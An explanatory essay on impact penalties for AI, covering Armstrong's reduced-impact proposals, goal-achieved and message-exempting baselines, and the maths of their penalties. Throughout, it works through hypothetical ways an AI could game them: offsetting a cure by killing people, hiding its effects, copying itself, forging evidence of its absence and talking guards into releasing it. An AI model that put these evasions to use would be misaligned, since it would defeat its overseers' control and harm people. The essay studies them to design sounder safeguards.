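# Impact baselines in which an AI's goal is achieved by some other cause

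## Why the goal's own consequences distort an impact penalty

Designers subtract an impact penalty from an AI's score in proportion to how far its actions move the world from a baseline, which is the world they choose for comparison. The idea comes from AI safety research and is meant for powerful AIs with crude goals. Take an AI with the goal of curing cancer. If it is weak, it will look for compounds that attack tumour cells, as intended. If it is very powerful, it could also rid the world of cancer by killing all the patients. Designers could try to list everything the AI must not do, but the list would have to grow with the AI's abilities. With an impact penalty, they instead keep the crude goal and penalize the AI for changing the world.

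Curing cancer changes the world a great deal. Patients live longer, hospitals lose income, and populations grow. If the baseline is a world where the AI did nothing, all of these changes count against the AI, and it may score best by curing nobody, or by doing something much worse. Several proposals, most of them by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, try to fix this with a goal-achieved baseline, which is a world where the AI did nothing and cancer went away through some other cause.

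### The formula and the inaction baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI a score with two parts:

$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here u measures how well the AI does its task, R is a penalty that rises with the AI's impact, and μ is a positive number that sets how much task success is needed to offset one unit of impact.

The task score u needs a ceiling. If it rose by one for every paperclip the AI made, without limit, enough paperclips would outweigh any penalty, however large, and the AI would go ahead. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want a bounded u whose maximum the AI can approach without much difficulty. Armstrong's 2012 post *The mathematics of reduced impact* gives an earlier example, in which u rises with each paperclip up to a thousand and then stays flat. An AI with a thousand clips can still gain a little by becoming more certain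 that it has a thousand, but a modest penalty outweighs that gain, and the penalty R has no ceiling.

The baseline is harder to define. According to Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, it is meant to represent what happens by default, which may not be what ought to happen, so that the AI is not penalized for changes it had no part in. The natural candidate is the inaction baseline, a world where the AI never starts, or where it is on but does nothing. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, allow both versions, which differ slightly because an idle AI's presence can affect its surroundings.

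To let a running AI estimate what the world would be like without it, Armstrong and Levinstein send its start signal down a wire that passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of blocking the signal. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts, and ¬X is the event that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. Since ¬X is an ordinary physical event with ordinary consequences, the AI can use its own probability model to estimate the future given ¬X and compare it with the future given X. Designers can make ¬X as rare as they like, short of impossible, because a conditional probability does not depend on how likely the condition is. They would also put the AI in a sealed box so that onlookers can't see whether it started, and any visible difference between the two futures comes from what the AI does. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge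 that this leaves a problem unresolved, because people who found the AI off would probably just try to start it again.

Comparing worlds atom by atom does not work, because a world with a running AI has zero probability given ¬X and a world without one has zero probability given X. At that level of detail, even an idle AI makes a total difference. Coarse-graining avoids this by treating worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen list of measured variables. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest including the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotational speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter. The list should run to millions or billions of items, as varied as possible, in the hope that no AI could gain much power without disturbing some of them. It should exclude variables too close to the AI. The AI's own electricity use would immediately reveal that it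 was running, whereas a whole county's consumption might vary enough to mask it.

If V<sub>w</sub> stands for the values that all these variables take in a world w, one candidate for the penalty is the largest gap in probability that the AI's presence makes to any such set of values:

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

This R is a difference between two probabilities, so taken literally it can never exceed 1, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that R has no ceiling. But Armstrong and Levinstein offer it as one option among several, and the problem with the cancer cure does not depend on it.

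Working with probabilities also handles some accidental effects. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then tips a very close election because of that breakfast. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted it from the fact that the AI was on. The election result is therefore about equally likely given X and given ¬X, so R hardly changes.

### What a cure does to the penalty

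The list of variables should include the death rate, because the penalty should catch things like a sudden jump in deaths. Given ¬X, cancer goes on killing people and the death rate very probably stays near its usual level, while given X and a working cure, it very probably falls. The two probability distributions then differ more, so R rises, and it generally rises further the better the cure works and the more people receive it. Removing the death rate from the list would not help much, because population, pension payments and hospital budgets all change with it.

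An AI that maximizes U can respond by doing nothing, which brings R to zero. It can cure people and hide the fact, so that governments and other researchers carry on as before. Or it can cure cancer and then kill about as many people as the cure saved, which returns the death rate to what it would have been. This last plan is called offsetting, because the AI cancels the consequences of its own success so that the world matches the baseline again. The plan is horrific, but it scores well under the formula. u is at its maximum because the cancer is gone, and R is low because the statistics look normal.

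Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, attribute offsetting to what designers leave out of the reward. A designer rewards the state that marks the task as complete, but usually not the consequences that made the task worth doing (in this case, patients going on with their lives), because in all but simple tasks nobody can list them all. When the penalty falls on those consequences, u therefore contains no reward to counter it. Krakovna and colleagues observed offsetting in a simple simulation in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), where an agent collected its reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt and then put the vase back.

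The best-known repair restarts the comparison at every step, measuring the AI's next action against what would happen if it did nothing instead. Under this stepwise inaction baseline, the cured world becomes the new default once the cure is out, so the AI gains nothing by undoing the cure. But if the penalty counts delayed effects, the AI is still penalized once for the lower death rate, when it releases the cure. The repair also removes the incentive for useful offsetting along with the harmful kind. For example, an AI that had to open the front door to go shopping has no reason to close it again. Krakovna and colleagues conclude in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) that whether an AI should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task. Lindner and colleagues call for a new baseline that would prevent harmful offsetting and allow useful offsetting.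 Armstrong's proposals predate this debate but bear on the same distinction.

### Why a different μ may not help

If the penalty is too heavy, designers could start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, and lower it gradually until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein do not think this is especially safe, because nobody knows the right value of μ or how fast to approach it. A designer might take a million steps while the AI stays idle, and then skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one on the next step. Armstrong had made a similar point in November 2013, in the post *Reduced impact AI*. For most weights, he wrote, the AI either ignores the penalty and maximizes its goal, or does nothing in a very complicated way, and what happens in between is unclear.

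A narrow safe range for μ would be a practical nuisance, but there may be no safe range at all, which would be worse. If an AI answers even one question correctly, people may hear of it, build more AIs, change economic policy and write philosophy papers about it, and a clever AI can foresee much of this. Every useful act would then have a large impact, and a μ low enough to permit it would permit other large impacts too.

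A commenter on another of Armstrong's posts, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (February 2013), turned this into a dilemma. The AI in that post has to build one paperclip. The commenter argued that with a strong penalty, it will refuse, since people will react to the paperclip. With a weaker penalty, it may build the paperclip, but it may also take over the world very carefully to make sure nobody ever finds out. Armstrong's set-up avoids the first half of the dilemma by stipulating that nobody watches the AI and that a bomb destroys the paperclip after an hour. That is reasonable for a first model, but it means that nobody gets a paperclip, and Armstrong left the problem of extracting useful work for later.

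### Adding a third world to the comparison

The goal-achieved baseline addresses the problem by changing what R measures. If the AI's goal is to cure cancer, there are three worlds to compare. In the AI-off world, the AI never starts and cancer remains. In the cured-anyway world, the AI never starts but something else, such as a university laboratory, finds the cure. In the AI's world, the AI is on and cures cancer. The difference between the AI-off world and the AI's world includes everything that follows from having a cure, plus the AI's other effects. Comparing the AI's world with the cured-anyway world instead should leave only those other effects.

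An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let R be the sum of the changes in all the measured variables, in arbitrary units, and suppose the cured-anyway world is 80 units from the AI-off world. An AI that cures cancer openly, and does little else, ends up 83 units from the AI-off world and 3 units from the cured-anyway world. Let a cure be worth u = 100, and let μ = 2.

| What the AI does | u | Gap from AI-off world | Score | Gap from matching world | Score |
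|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cures cancer openly | 100 | 83 | −66 | 3 | 94 |
| Cures cancer and hides it | 100 | 40 | 20 | 45 | 10 |
| Cures cancer, then kills as many as it saved | 100 | 10 | 80 | 78 | −56 |

The "matching world" is the world where the AI is off but the same result happens anyway. For the three plans that cure cancer, this is the cured-anyway world. The idle AI cures nobody, so its matching world is the AI-off world, and it still scores zero.

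Under the inaction baseline, the murderous plan scores highest and the open cure scores lowest. Both earn the full 100 for the cure, but the murderous plan has the smaller gap, so it scores higher than the open cure at every positive μ. Even if the AI could not hide or offset anything, μ would have to drop below about 1.2 (100 divided by 83) before the open cure scored higher than doing nothing. At that μ, the AI would accept up to 83 units of any kind of damage for the sake of a cure.

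The goal-achieved baseline changes how the AI's options rank. Killing people moves the AI's world away from this baseline, because the former cancer patients are alive in it. The open cure beats idleness for any μ below about 33, so designers can penalize side effects far more heavily. At μ = 20, the AI does better by staying idle than by producing a cure with more than 5 units of side effects.

The table assumes that there is a single world in which cancer is cured anyway, and that the AI can estimate its distance from that world. But cancer could go away in many ways, and a cure that emerges over thirty years of trials leaves a rather different world from one that appears overnight.

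### Where the idea came from

Armstrong's 2012 post already included the chance event, the bounded goal and a version of coarse-graining called "twenty (million) questions". It set aside the social effects of a successful AI, which Armstrong admitted were tricky to ignore. In the comments, a reader suggested a simple goal-achieved baseline, comparing the AI's world with one where a dummy program runs through a billion empty instructions and then prints the same answer. The February 2013 post worked through the paperclip example, and the November 2013 post exempted the AI's message by comparing it with the same message produced by random noise. Armstrong's paper with Levinstein, dated 2015, collected these ideas and added the use of a human, a chatbot or a random pick as a stand-in for the AI. Armstrong announced it in May 2017 in *Paper on reduced impact ideas*.

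Later experiments mostly used other baselines. Lindner and colleagues found in 2021 that recent work mainly used the inaction baseline and its stepwise variant, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise one. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes impact measures in general as limited to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds. So goal-achieved baselines are supported by argument but have had little direct testing.

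The three versions of the proposal exempt different things from the penalty. In the message version, the AI may affect the world through the content of one output, such as a set of coordinates, and the baseline is a world where the same output appeared by chance. In the success version, the two worlds share a good result, such as an investor's fortune growing tenfold in a year, but the advice behind it may differ. The goal-state version exempts a condition of the world, such as the absence of cancer, along with whatever that condition causes. Lindner and colleagues sketch how a causal diagram could support this last version: the task's consequences are what the goal state directly causes, and the AI should leave those in place but may undo everything else.

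## Exempting the AI's message by comparing it with a random one

Armstrong worked out the message version in *Reduced impact AI* in November 2013, using a story about a comet heading for Earth. Governments have built a giant laser on the moon that could vaporize the comet, but they lack the data to aim it precisely, so they ask a superintelligent AI for the coordinates. The AI has the crude goal of saving all humans. It can move around, and nobody has seriously tried to contain it. Armstrong wants it to hand over the coordinates, do nothing else, and switch itself off.

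A commenter objected that anyone who can predict the collision could probably aim the laser with ordinary software. Armstrong replied that the laser was only an illustration. The illustration is useful because it is close to the worst case for an inaction baseline. The AI's answer determines whether the planet stays habitable, so almost every variable on the list will differ between the world with the AI and the world without it. An AI heavily penalized for such differences would be expected to let the comet hit.

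### A wire that either the AI or a gas can write to

The AI sends its message, O, down a single wire, the output channel. The designers set things up so that nobody gets useful information from the AI by any other route. If the start signal fails (¬X), the AI stays off, and random fluctuations in a gas, for example in its pressure, produce a message on the wire instead.

The gas will nearly always type gibberish, but it can type any message, including the exact coordinates the AI would have sent. Armstrong and Levinstein include a random source of this kind so that P(O|¬X), the probability of the message given that the AI is off, is above zero. The formula works however small this probability is, but if it were zero, a probability conditional on both ¬X and O would be undefined.

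The baseline is then a very lucky world. The AI never started, the gas happened to type the right coordinates, the laser fired, and the comet is gone. Earth survives in this world and in the AI's world alike, so survival and everything that follows from it cancel out of the comparison. In the notation of the earlier formula, the penalty becomes:

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O) \right|$$

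The only change is that both probabilities are now conditioned on O. A sensible message on the wire is overwhelming evidence that the AI was on, since a gas would almost never produce one. Conditioning on O removes that evidence from the penalty but leaves any other evidence. If the AI has also copied itself onto a computer in another country, the copy will affect the first probability but not the second.

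The design also deals with the public reaction, which was the main reason for doubting that any useful AI could have a low impact. The AI works in a closed room, so people outside who read the coordinates off the wire can't tell whether the AI or the gas produced them. In the lucky world they will presumably credit the AI, then build more AIs and write the same philosophy papers as if it had been on. Armstrong divides the output into the message and the confirmation that the AI exists and works. With the comet, the message also serves as the confirmation. For other tasks, Armstrong considered adding a video feed of the AI to the output channel, so that whatever people learned from watching it would also escape the penalty, but warned that filming such an AI isn't safe.

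This amounts to a rule against back channels, meaning any routes of influence other than the permitted one. Armstrong describes the result as a "no back channels for action" AI rather than a reduced impact AI as such. The AI is not penalized for anything its message through the wire does to the world, however large the effect, so the message itself can be dangerous. Armstrong raised the option of reducing the penalty for effects through the wire instead of removing it. Some effects may not need an exemption. For example, if a constant stream of paperclips already flows through the room and nobody counts them carefully, the AI can add a few and still leave no sign of itself. In *High impact from low impact* (April 2015), Armstrong wrote that the special channel "feels like cheating" and looked for designs that did not need one.

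### Searching for traces fifty years later

The formula above comes from the 2015 paper with Levinstein. The 2013 post has a different penalty, based on the idea that an impact nobody can detect is small. If investigators search the whole solar system in fifty years and can't find any evidence for or against the existence of a certain Mr. Y, then Mr. Y probably did very little. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no record.

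A clever AI could deceive human investigators or kill them all, so Armstrong makes the investigation hypothetical and has the AI estimate its result in advance.

The first is the evidence, S. Armstrong takes a slice of spacetime fifty years in the future, about a metre thick in the time direction, so that everything must pass through it to reach a later date. S is the position and velocity of every particle in that slice, with some noise added. The noise is needed because, in a deterministic universe, perfect data about the future would allow a perfect reconstruction of the past, and every AI would be detectable however little it had done.

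The second is the investigator, P, an idealized reasoner with almost unlimited memory and computing time. Nobody has to build P. The real AI has a bounded reasoner, P′, which can make sensible guesses about what P would conclude, much as a student can guess that a professor would solve a problem the student can't. P′ has to imagine worlds in which the AI never started, so Armstrong forbids the AI from reasoning that it must exist because it is thinking.

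The third is a concealing room, which hides whether the AI started, as the sealed box does in the 2015 paper. The room contains enough tools for the AI to do whatever it likes. After an hour, the designers overwrite the AI's mind and shake the room thoroughly.

For each possible slice, P compares two probabilities. One is the probability of that slice if the AI was on and sent O. The other is its probability if the AI was off and the gas typed the same message, which Armstrong writes as Õ, because O alone would leave open the possibility that some hidden intelligence had typed it. B stands for background knowledge about the world before the start signal. If the ratio of the two is large, the slice contains strong evidence that the AI was on. If it is near 1, the slice says little either way. The AI picks the action a that maximizes:

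$$E'(u \mid a) \;-\; \lambda\, E'\!\left( \frac{P(S^a \mid X, O^a, B)}{P(S^a \mid \neg X, \tilde{O}^a, B)} \;\middle|\; a \right)$$

E′ is the AI's expected value under P′. The task score u lies between 0 and 1, and λ has the same role as μ in the later paper. The superscripts show that the slice and the message both depend on the action.

### Objections to the slice

One commenter pointed out that an AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the fiftieth putting everything back. Another thought the AI would have no hope of doing this, because it would have to recreate the people, art and engineering that those decades would otherwise have produced. It would also have to intercept the light that had already left the solar system carrying images of what really happened, and then hide any mirrors it used to do so. Armstrong agreed and suggested making the data in S more precise further from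 Earth, where a harmless AI would have no effect anyway. The first commenter had also proposed a second slice at sixty years, to catch anything the AI had arranged to stay hidden until after the first. Armstrong liked this and suggested covering the whole interval between the two.

The amount of noise is harder to choose. A commenter argued that too much would let the AI take over the world undetected, while too little would mean P always found the AI, making the ratio enormous even if the AI had done nothing outside its room. Armstrong thought a wide range of noise levels would avoid both problems. After fifty years, events inside the room would be very hard to reconstruct even from fairly clean data, but an AI spreading across the universe would be obvious even in bad data, if only because people would have broadcast messages about it.

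Later versions depend less on getting the noise right. In *Reduced impact in practice*, Armstrong (2014) describes an idea developed with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Two computers run in similar shielded rooms. One calculates digits of the number e for a while before someone deletes the program, and the other runs an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. Fifty years later, a hypothetical superintelligence samples random data about the universe until it has 90-to-1 evidence about whether each computer was on. The AI counts as low impact if the superintelligence would need as much data to detect it as to detect the harmless program. The harmless program is a sensible reference point because even it emitted some radiation. Armstrong also noticed a loophole. The AI could take over the universe and write everywhere that the other program had run, which would make both computers equally easy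 to detect. Armstrong tentatively suggested counting only evidence about the program that isn't also evidence about the AI.

Armstrong and Levinstein use a simpler form of sampling. P receives a growing random fraction of the data in the slice, and R is the fraction at which the expected ratio of probabilities, or its inverse, passes 10. They again hold O fixed on both sides to exempt the message. Their formula subtracts R from the score, but the term should have the opposite sign. A stealthier AI has a larger R on this definition, because P needs more data to find it, so subtracting R would reward the AI for leaving traces.

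### The lowest penalty the 2013 rule allows

Armstrong's post does not derive the smallest value that the expected ratio can take, but a few lines of algebra give it. Write p(S) for the probability of a slice given that the AI was on and sent O, and q(S) for its probability given that the AI was off and the gas typed O. Suppose also that the AI's own estimates match P's. Since the AI knows that it is on, it expects slices to turn up with probability p. Its expected ratio is then:

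$$\sum_S p(S)\,\frac{p(S)}{q(S)} = \sum_S \frac{p(S)^2}{q(S)}$$

Statisticians often measure the difference between two distributions with the chi-squared divergence, which adds up the squared gaps and divides each by q. If we expand the square and use the fact that p and q each sum to 1, we get:

$$\chi^2(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_S \frac{(p(S)-q(S))^2}{q(S)} = \sum_S \frac{p(S)^2}{q(S)} - 2 + 1$$

The expected ratio is therefore 1 + χ². Since χ² is a sum of squares divided by positive numbers, it can't be negative, and it is zero only if p and q agree on every slice. So the penalty is at least 1, and the AI reaches that minimum only if the future looks exactly as it would have after a lucky message from the gas.

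The same result follows from an old identity about ratios of this kind, which statisticians call Bayes factors. *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing–Good Identities for Bayes Factors* (Okada, 2026) gives the general form. In one special case, if we average the ratio over futures in which the AI was off, weighting by q instead of p, the result is always exactly 1, whatever the AI does. So the penalty works only because the AI averages over the futures it expects when it is on.

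The minimum also depends on the AI's estimates matching P's. If they don't, the expected ratio can drop below 1. For example, P might be fooled by forged records showing that the start signal had failed. The AI could then gain by planting them, since they would be evidence of its own absence. It can't gain more than λ this way, because a ratio can't fall below zero, but it is still rewarded for deception. Armstrong and Levinstein's sampling version also tests the inverse ratio, so misleading evidence counts against the AI just as true evidence does.

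### Two plans for saving the Earth

Suppose the coordinates take 20 bits, so there are 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) possible messages. Exactly one of them saves the Earth, and the gas is equally likely to type any of them. The two measured variables are the message on the wire and whether the slice contains a certain kind of trace, such as unexplained software running on a distant computer. Other causes can leave the same trace, so its probability is 0.001 even if the AI never ran.

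Under plan one, the AI sends the correct coordinates and does nothing else, and the probability of a trace stays at 0.001. Under plan two, it sends the same coordinates but also copies itself to a computer elsewhere, which raises the probability to 0.9. All these numbers are invented.

| Penalty | Plan one | Plan two |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap, inaction baseline | 0.999 | 0.900 |
| Expected ratio, inaction baseline | about 1 million | about 849 million |
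| Largest gap, O held fixed | 0 | 0.899 |
| Expected ratio, O held fixed | 1 | about 810 |

In the first row, both plans get nearly the maximum penalty, because both save the Earth, which would almost certainly be lost with the AI off. Plan two does slightly better. No value of μ could make an AI with this penalty save the Earth without copying itself.

With O held fixed, plan one costs nothing extra. The figure of 810 for plan two comes straight from the formula for the expected ratio:

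$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.001} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.999} \approx 810$$

The expected ratio does separate the plans under the inaction baseline too, and by the same factor of 810. This is because the evidence splits into two factors:

$$\frac{P(S,O \mid X)}{P(S,O \mid \neg X)} = \frac{P(O \mid X)}{P(O \mid \neg X)} \times \frac{P(S \mid X,O)}{P(S \mid \neg X,O)}$$

The first factor on the right is the evidence from the message, which is 2<sup>20</sup> in this example, and the second is the evidence from everything else. Holding O fixed removes only the first factor.

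Deleting it makes λ much easier to choose. Suppose saving the Earth is worth u = 0.99, doing nothing is worth 0 and has the minimum ratio of 1, and the extra copy would raise u to 1 by guarding humanity against other threats. Under the inaction baseline, plan one beats doing nothing only if λ is below about one millionth, and this limit halves with every bit the designers add to the message. With O held fixed, plan one beats doing nothing at any λ, since the two have the same penalty. λ then only has to be large enough to outweigh the 0.01 that the copy adds, so any value above about 0.000013 will do. A real plan one would leave some small trace of its own, so λ would still have an upper limit, but the designers could choose from a much wider range.

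They would still have to pick a number, and Armstrong offers no method for picking it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tries to avoid this choice by replacing a fixed λ with one that the system keeps adjusting as it runs, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. It builds on a different impact penalty, which measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals.

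### Why the largest gap is a poor measure

Plan two did better than plan one in the table's first row because it split its probability between two outcomes, trace and no trace, so neither gap was quite as large as plan one's single gap. The effect becomes severe with more outcomes.

Suppose two distributions over worlds are each spread evenly over 2<sup>30</sup> cells (about a billion), where a cell is a group of worlds that agree on all the measured variables, and no cell belongs to both. Observing the measured variables would show which distribution a world came from. But each cell has a probability of 2<sup>−30</sup> under one distribution and zero under the other, so the largest gap in probability is less than one billionth. An R based on the largest gap would treat the two distributions as practically identical.

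*$\ell_p$ Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (Waggoner, 2014) shows that two thinly spread distributions can share no outcomes and still be close on a whole family of measures, of which the largest gap is the extreme case. Adding up the squared gaps and taking the square root doesn't help much, since the result in the example above is only about 0.00004. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Batu, Fortnow and colleagues, 2010) makes the same point about that measure.

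Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse-graining produces just such thinly spread distributions. Thirty unpredictable yes-or-no variables make 2<sup>30</sup> cells, and their list would be far longer. Suppose we add thirty such variables to the comet example, each recording whether it rains in a certain town on a certain day. Assume that rain is as likely as not in each case and that the AI affects none of them. Every cell then splits into about a billion smaller ones. With O held fixed, plan two's penalty drops from 0.899 to less than one billionth, although the AI behaves no better than before. Adding more variables, the precaution that Armstrong and Levinstein recommend, would therefore gradually shrink the penalty they offer as an example toward zero. The largest gap would still be large for an AI that forced the world into one particular cell, rainfall included, but an AI can do a great deal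 of harm without controlling the rainfall. They do add that "softer" versions of the maximum could work, and at least one of them does.

That measure is the total variation distance, which looks for the largest gap over any set of cells instead of any single cell. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) gives the standard definition, along with an equivalent formula that is easier to compute:

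$$d_{TV}(p,q) = \max_{A} \left| p(A) - q(A) \right| = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_w \left| p(w) - q(w) \right|$$

For the two distributions with no cells in common, let A be all the cells in the first. A has probability 1 under the first distribution and 0 under the second, so the distance is 1, the maximum. In the comet example with O held fixed, plan two scores 0.899 with or without the rain, because A can be all the cells that contain a trace, whatever the weather. The expected ratio also stays at 810, because the rain has the same probability in the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

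Armstrong started with a measure very close to total variation. *The mathematics of reduced impact* adds up the absolute gaps over all the coarse-grained worlds, which gives twice the total variation distance. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* uses a weighted sum of these gaps. The maximum first appeared in the 2015 paper.

Total variation depends only on probabilities, so an AI that takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing everyone may add no more than 0.001 to its penalty. A commenter on the February 2013 post objected that measures based on the overlap between distributions can be low even when the AI is running a small risk of an enormous impact. Total variation also ignores how much two cells differ. If the price of strawberries was on the list and otherwise certain, and the AI predictably raised it by one cent, the distance would be 1, the same as for the end of the world. Naiff and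 Goel suggest a measure that does account for the size of changes, the expected value of the largest change in any one variable. But somebody then has to decide how to weigh changes in different variables against each other, such as a one-cent rise in the price of strawberries against a death.

The expected ratio is better at catching small risks. If an outcome has a probability of one in a thousand under p but only one in a billion under q, it adds 1,000 to the expected ratio, because the squared probability of one in a million is divided by one in a billion. The same sensitivity makes the ratio hard to estimate. An outcome with a probability of one in a million under p and one in 10<sup>15</sup> under q also adds 1,000, but an AI that simulated a thousand futures would almost certainly miss it and conclude that its plan was safe. Okada shows that estimates of this kind can have infinite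 variance even when the true average is finite, and proposes averaging the square root of the ratio instead, which keeps the variance finite for every pair of distributions that rule out the same outcomes. Okada was writing about checks on statistical software and doesn't discuss AI, but the result suggests that a bounded reasoner could more easily estimate a penalty based on square roots accurately. Such a penalty would also respond much less to rare disasters, so designers would give up some of the ratio's protection.

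### How the design differs from confinement

The design, with its closed room and single wire, looks a lot like boxing, the older idea of locking an AI in a sealed computer and letting it communicate only through a narrow channel. A commenter on the 2013 post asked what Armstrong's version added, arguing that the AI either can escape through the wire or can't, and that an elaborate goal doesn't change that.

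Armstrong conceded that there was little difference for now between a really well boxed AI and a reduced impact one, but called the new design "an epistemic boxing, not a physical one". The AI's room has to be private but doesn't need to be strong. The AI could walk out, but the penalty is supposed to make it not want to. The cloud of antimatter in the February 2013 design was likewise meant to erase small traces, not to hold the AI in.

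A second commenter argued for the new kind of box because an ordinary one becomes less secure as the AI becomes more capable. Even a computer with no network connection gives off sound and electromagnetic waves, and a superintelligence might discover physics that its guards don't know about. It can also offer the guards things in return for letting it out. With a low-impact goal, greater ability should help, because a more capable AI is better at predicting and avoiding its own side effects. Armstrong agreed, comparing the method to having the AI design its own box.

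This holds only if the goal is right. Unlike a steel wall, which works whatever the AI believes, the penalty relies on the AI's model of the world. The AI has to identify the event X correctly, know which wire is the output channel and make fair guesses about P. Armstrong accepted in the comments that the method fails if the symbols in the formula don't refer to the right things. Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that an AI might change P′ when it modifies itself. They argue that an AI committed to low impact should want its successors to have the same commitment, but admit that this is not fully reassuring.

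Armstrong argues that these are at least the easier problems. Another commenter had asked why anyone who could solve them wouldn't go straight to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer. Armstrong answered that this would mean solving moral problems, whereas reduced impact requires an AI to understand physics and locate objects. Specifying a particular wire to an AI does seem easier than specifying human values, though in 2013 nobody knew how to do either reliably.

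The first commenter is still right that, however good the box, people want answers from the AI, and a dangerous answer can leave through the wire in either design. Armstrong didn't dispute this, and said that the approach leaves the output channel as the only unsafe part of the system. That still helps, because the designers can concentrate on one short message instead of on everything a superintelligence might do. They can also combine the two methods. An AI with a penalty on back channels could work in a room that is strong as well as private, and the walls would offer some protection if the penalty contained a mistake.

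## Why a lucky message points to a hidden cause, and how to rule that out

The comparison with a lucky gas works only if the baseline has no AI in it. Armstrong first described that world as one in which the start signal failed (¬X) but the message O appeared on the wire anyway. In *Reduced impact AI*, he credits the AI researcher Daniel Dewey with noticing that these facts do not imply that the AI stayed off. If the signal failed and perfect coordinates still appeared on the wire, it is more likely that something else, such as a cosmic ray, started the AI and the AI wrote the message than that a gas produced it. An AI that estimates the baseline with ordinary probabilities will reach the same conclusion, so the world it compares itself with will contain an AI.

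### When the gas stops being the best explanation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, shows when this happens. Let H be the hypothesis that a stray event started the AI despite the blocked signal, and G the hypothesis that nothing started it and the gas typed the message. After someone reads O, the odds between them are:

$$\frac{P(H \mid \neg X, O)}{P(G \mid \neg X, O)} = \frac{P(H \mid \neg X)}{P(G \mid \neg X)} \times \frac{P(O \mid H, \neg X)}{P(O \mid G, \neg X)}$$

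The first factor on the right is the odds before anyone read the wire. The second compares how probable this particular message is under each hypothesis.

Suppose a stray event starts the AI once in every 10<sup>12</sup> blocked signals. The AI is still the same program, so it would almost certainly send the same message. The gas produces any given n-bit message with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>. The odds in favour of a stray start over the gas are then 2<sup>n</sup> divided by 10<sup>12</sup>.

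| Length of message | Chance that the gas types it | Odds of a stray start against the gas |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 in 10<sup>6</sup> | 1 to about 950,000 |
| 40 bits | 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> | about even |
| 100 bits | 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> to 1 |
| 1 kilobyte | 1 in 10<sup>2466</sup> | 10<sup>2454</sup> to 1 |

On these numbers, the 20-bit coordinates from the comet example are short enough, but the break-even point is only 40 bits, or five characters of plain text.

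The last row comes from a commenter on Armstrong's post, who considered a message of one kilobyte, or 8,192 bits. The gas would produce it by chance with probability 2<sup>−8192</sup>. (The commenter mistakenly converted this to one in 10<sup>27306</sup>, but the argument doesn't depend on that figure.) Almost any other explanation of the message would be more probable. The commenter suggested that aliens who can control chaotic systems might have arranged it as a prank, that the whole scene might be a simulation, or that some unknown intelligence might have worked out what the AI should say and manipulated the gas into saying it. Even an explanation with a prior probability of one in 10<sup>1000</sup> would be far more probable than chance, provided it made this message reasonably likely.

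### What a baseline with an AI in it permits

With no AI in the baseline, plan one for saving the Earth, which only sends the coordinates, had an expected ratio of 1. Plan two, which also raises the probability of a trace from 0.001 to 0.9, had an expected ratio of about 810.

If the message is 100 bits long, nearly all of the baseline's probability lies on worlds where a cosmic ray started the AI. That AI is the same program in the same situation, so it would presumably choose the same plan as the real one. Copies are then as likely in the baseline as in the AI's world, and the expected ratio is 1 for both plans and for any other plan, including a takeover of the planet.

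Things get worse if the hidden cause is some other intelligence. Suppose it leaves copies with probability 0.9, whatever the real AI does. Plan two now matches the baseline exactly and has a ratio of 1, while plan one has a ratio of:

$$\frac{0.001^2}{0.9} + \frac{0.999^2}{0.1} \approx 10$$

The AI now scores better by copying itself than by leaving the world alone.

The commenter with the kilobyte worried mostly about what the AI would believe about the world. If it accepted the simulation story, it might suppose that only its immediate surroundings existed and see no reason to spare the rest. Or it might expect the pranksters to undo anything it did. The AI doesn't have to believe any of this about the actual world, because it knows that its start signal got through. The odd beliefs affect only its estimate of the baseline, but that is enough to do harm, because damage adds little to the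 measured impact when the baseline contains similar damage.

A baseline like this would also make disguise easier. Another commenter asked whether the AI could convince the hypothetical investigator that a different project had built a similar AI, and that this one had never started. Normally, the AI would have to forge a lot of evidence to do that. But if the baseline specifies only O, the message is already strong evidence for a story of that kind.

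### Specifying that the gas did it

Armstrong proposed replacing O in the baseline with Õ, which specifies that the gas, and nothing else, typed the message. Given ¬X and Õ, the message is no longer evidence for a cosmic ray, because Õ already specifies its cause. The probability of a stray start returns to one in 10<sup>12</sup>, and the expected ratios return to 1 and 810. Armstrong thought this was feasible because the design already assumes an AI that understands physical concepts.

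It is hard to define what counts as the gas producing the message. As the kilobyte commenter pointed out, a chaotic gas is still a physical system, so a powerful enough agent could predict and steer it. The gas would then have typed the message, but under the agent's direction. Undirected typing still has a probability of 2<sup>−8192</sup>, so Bayes' rule now favours a hidden director as strongly as it favoured the cosmic ray. The commenter proposed adding the condition that nobody had manipulated the noise for any "systematic reason", but wasn't sure how to formalize it.

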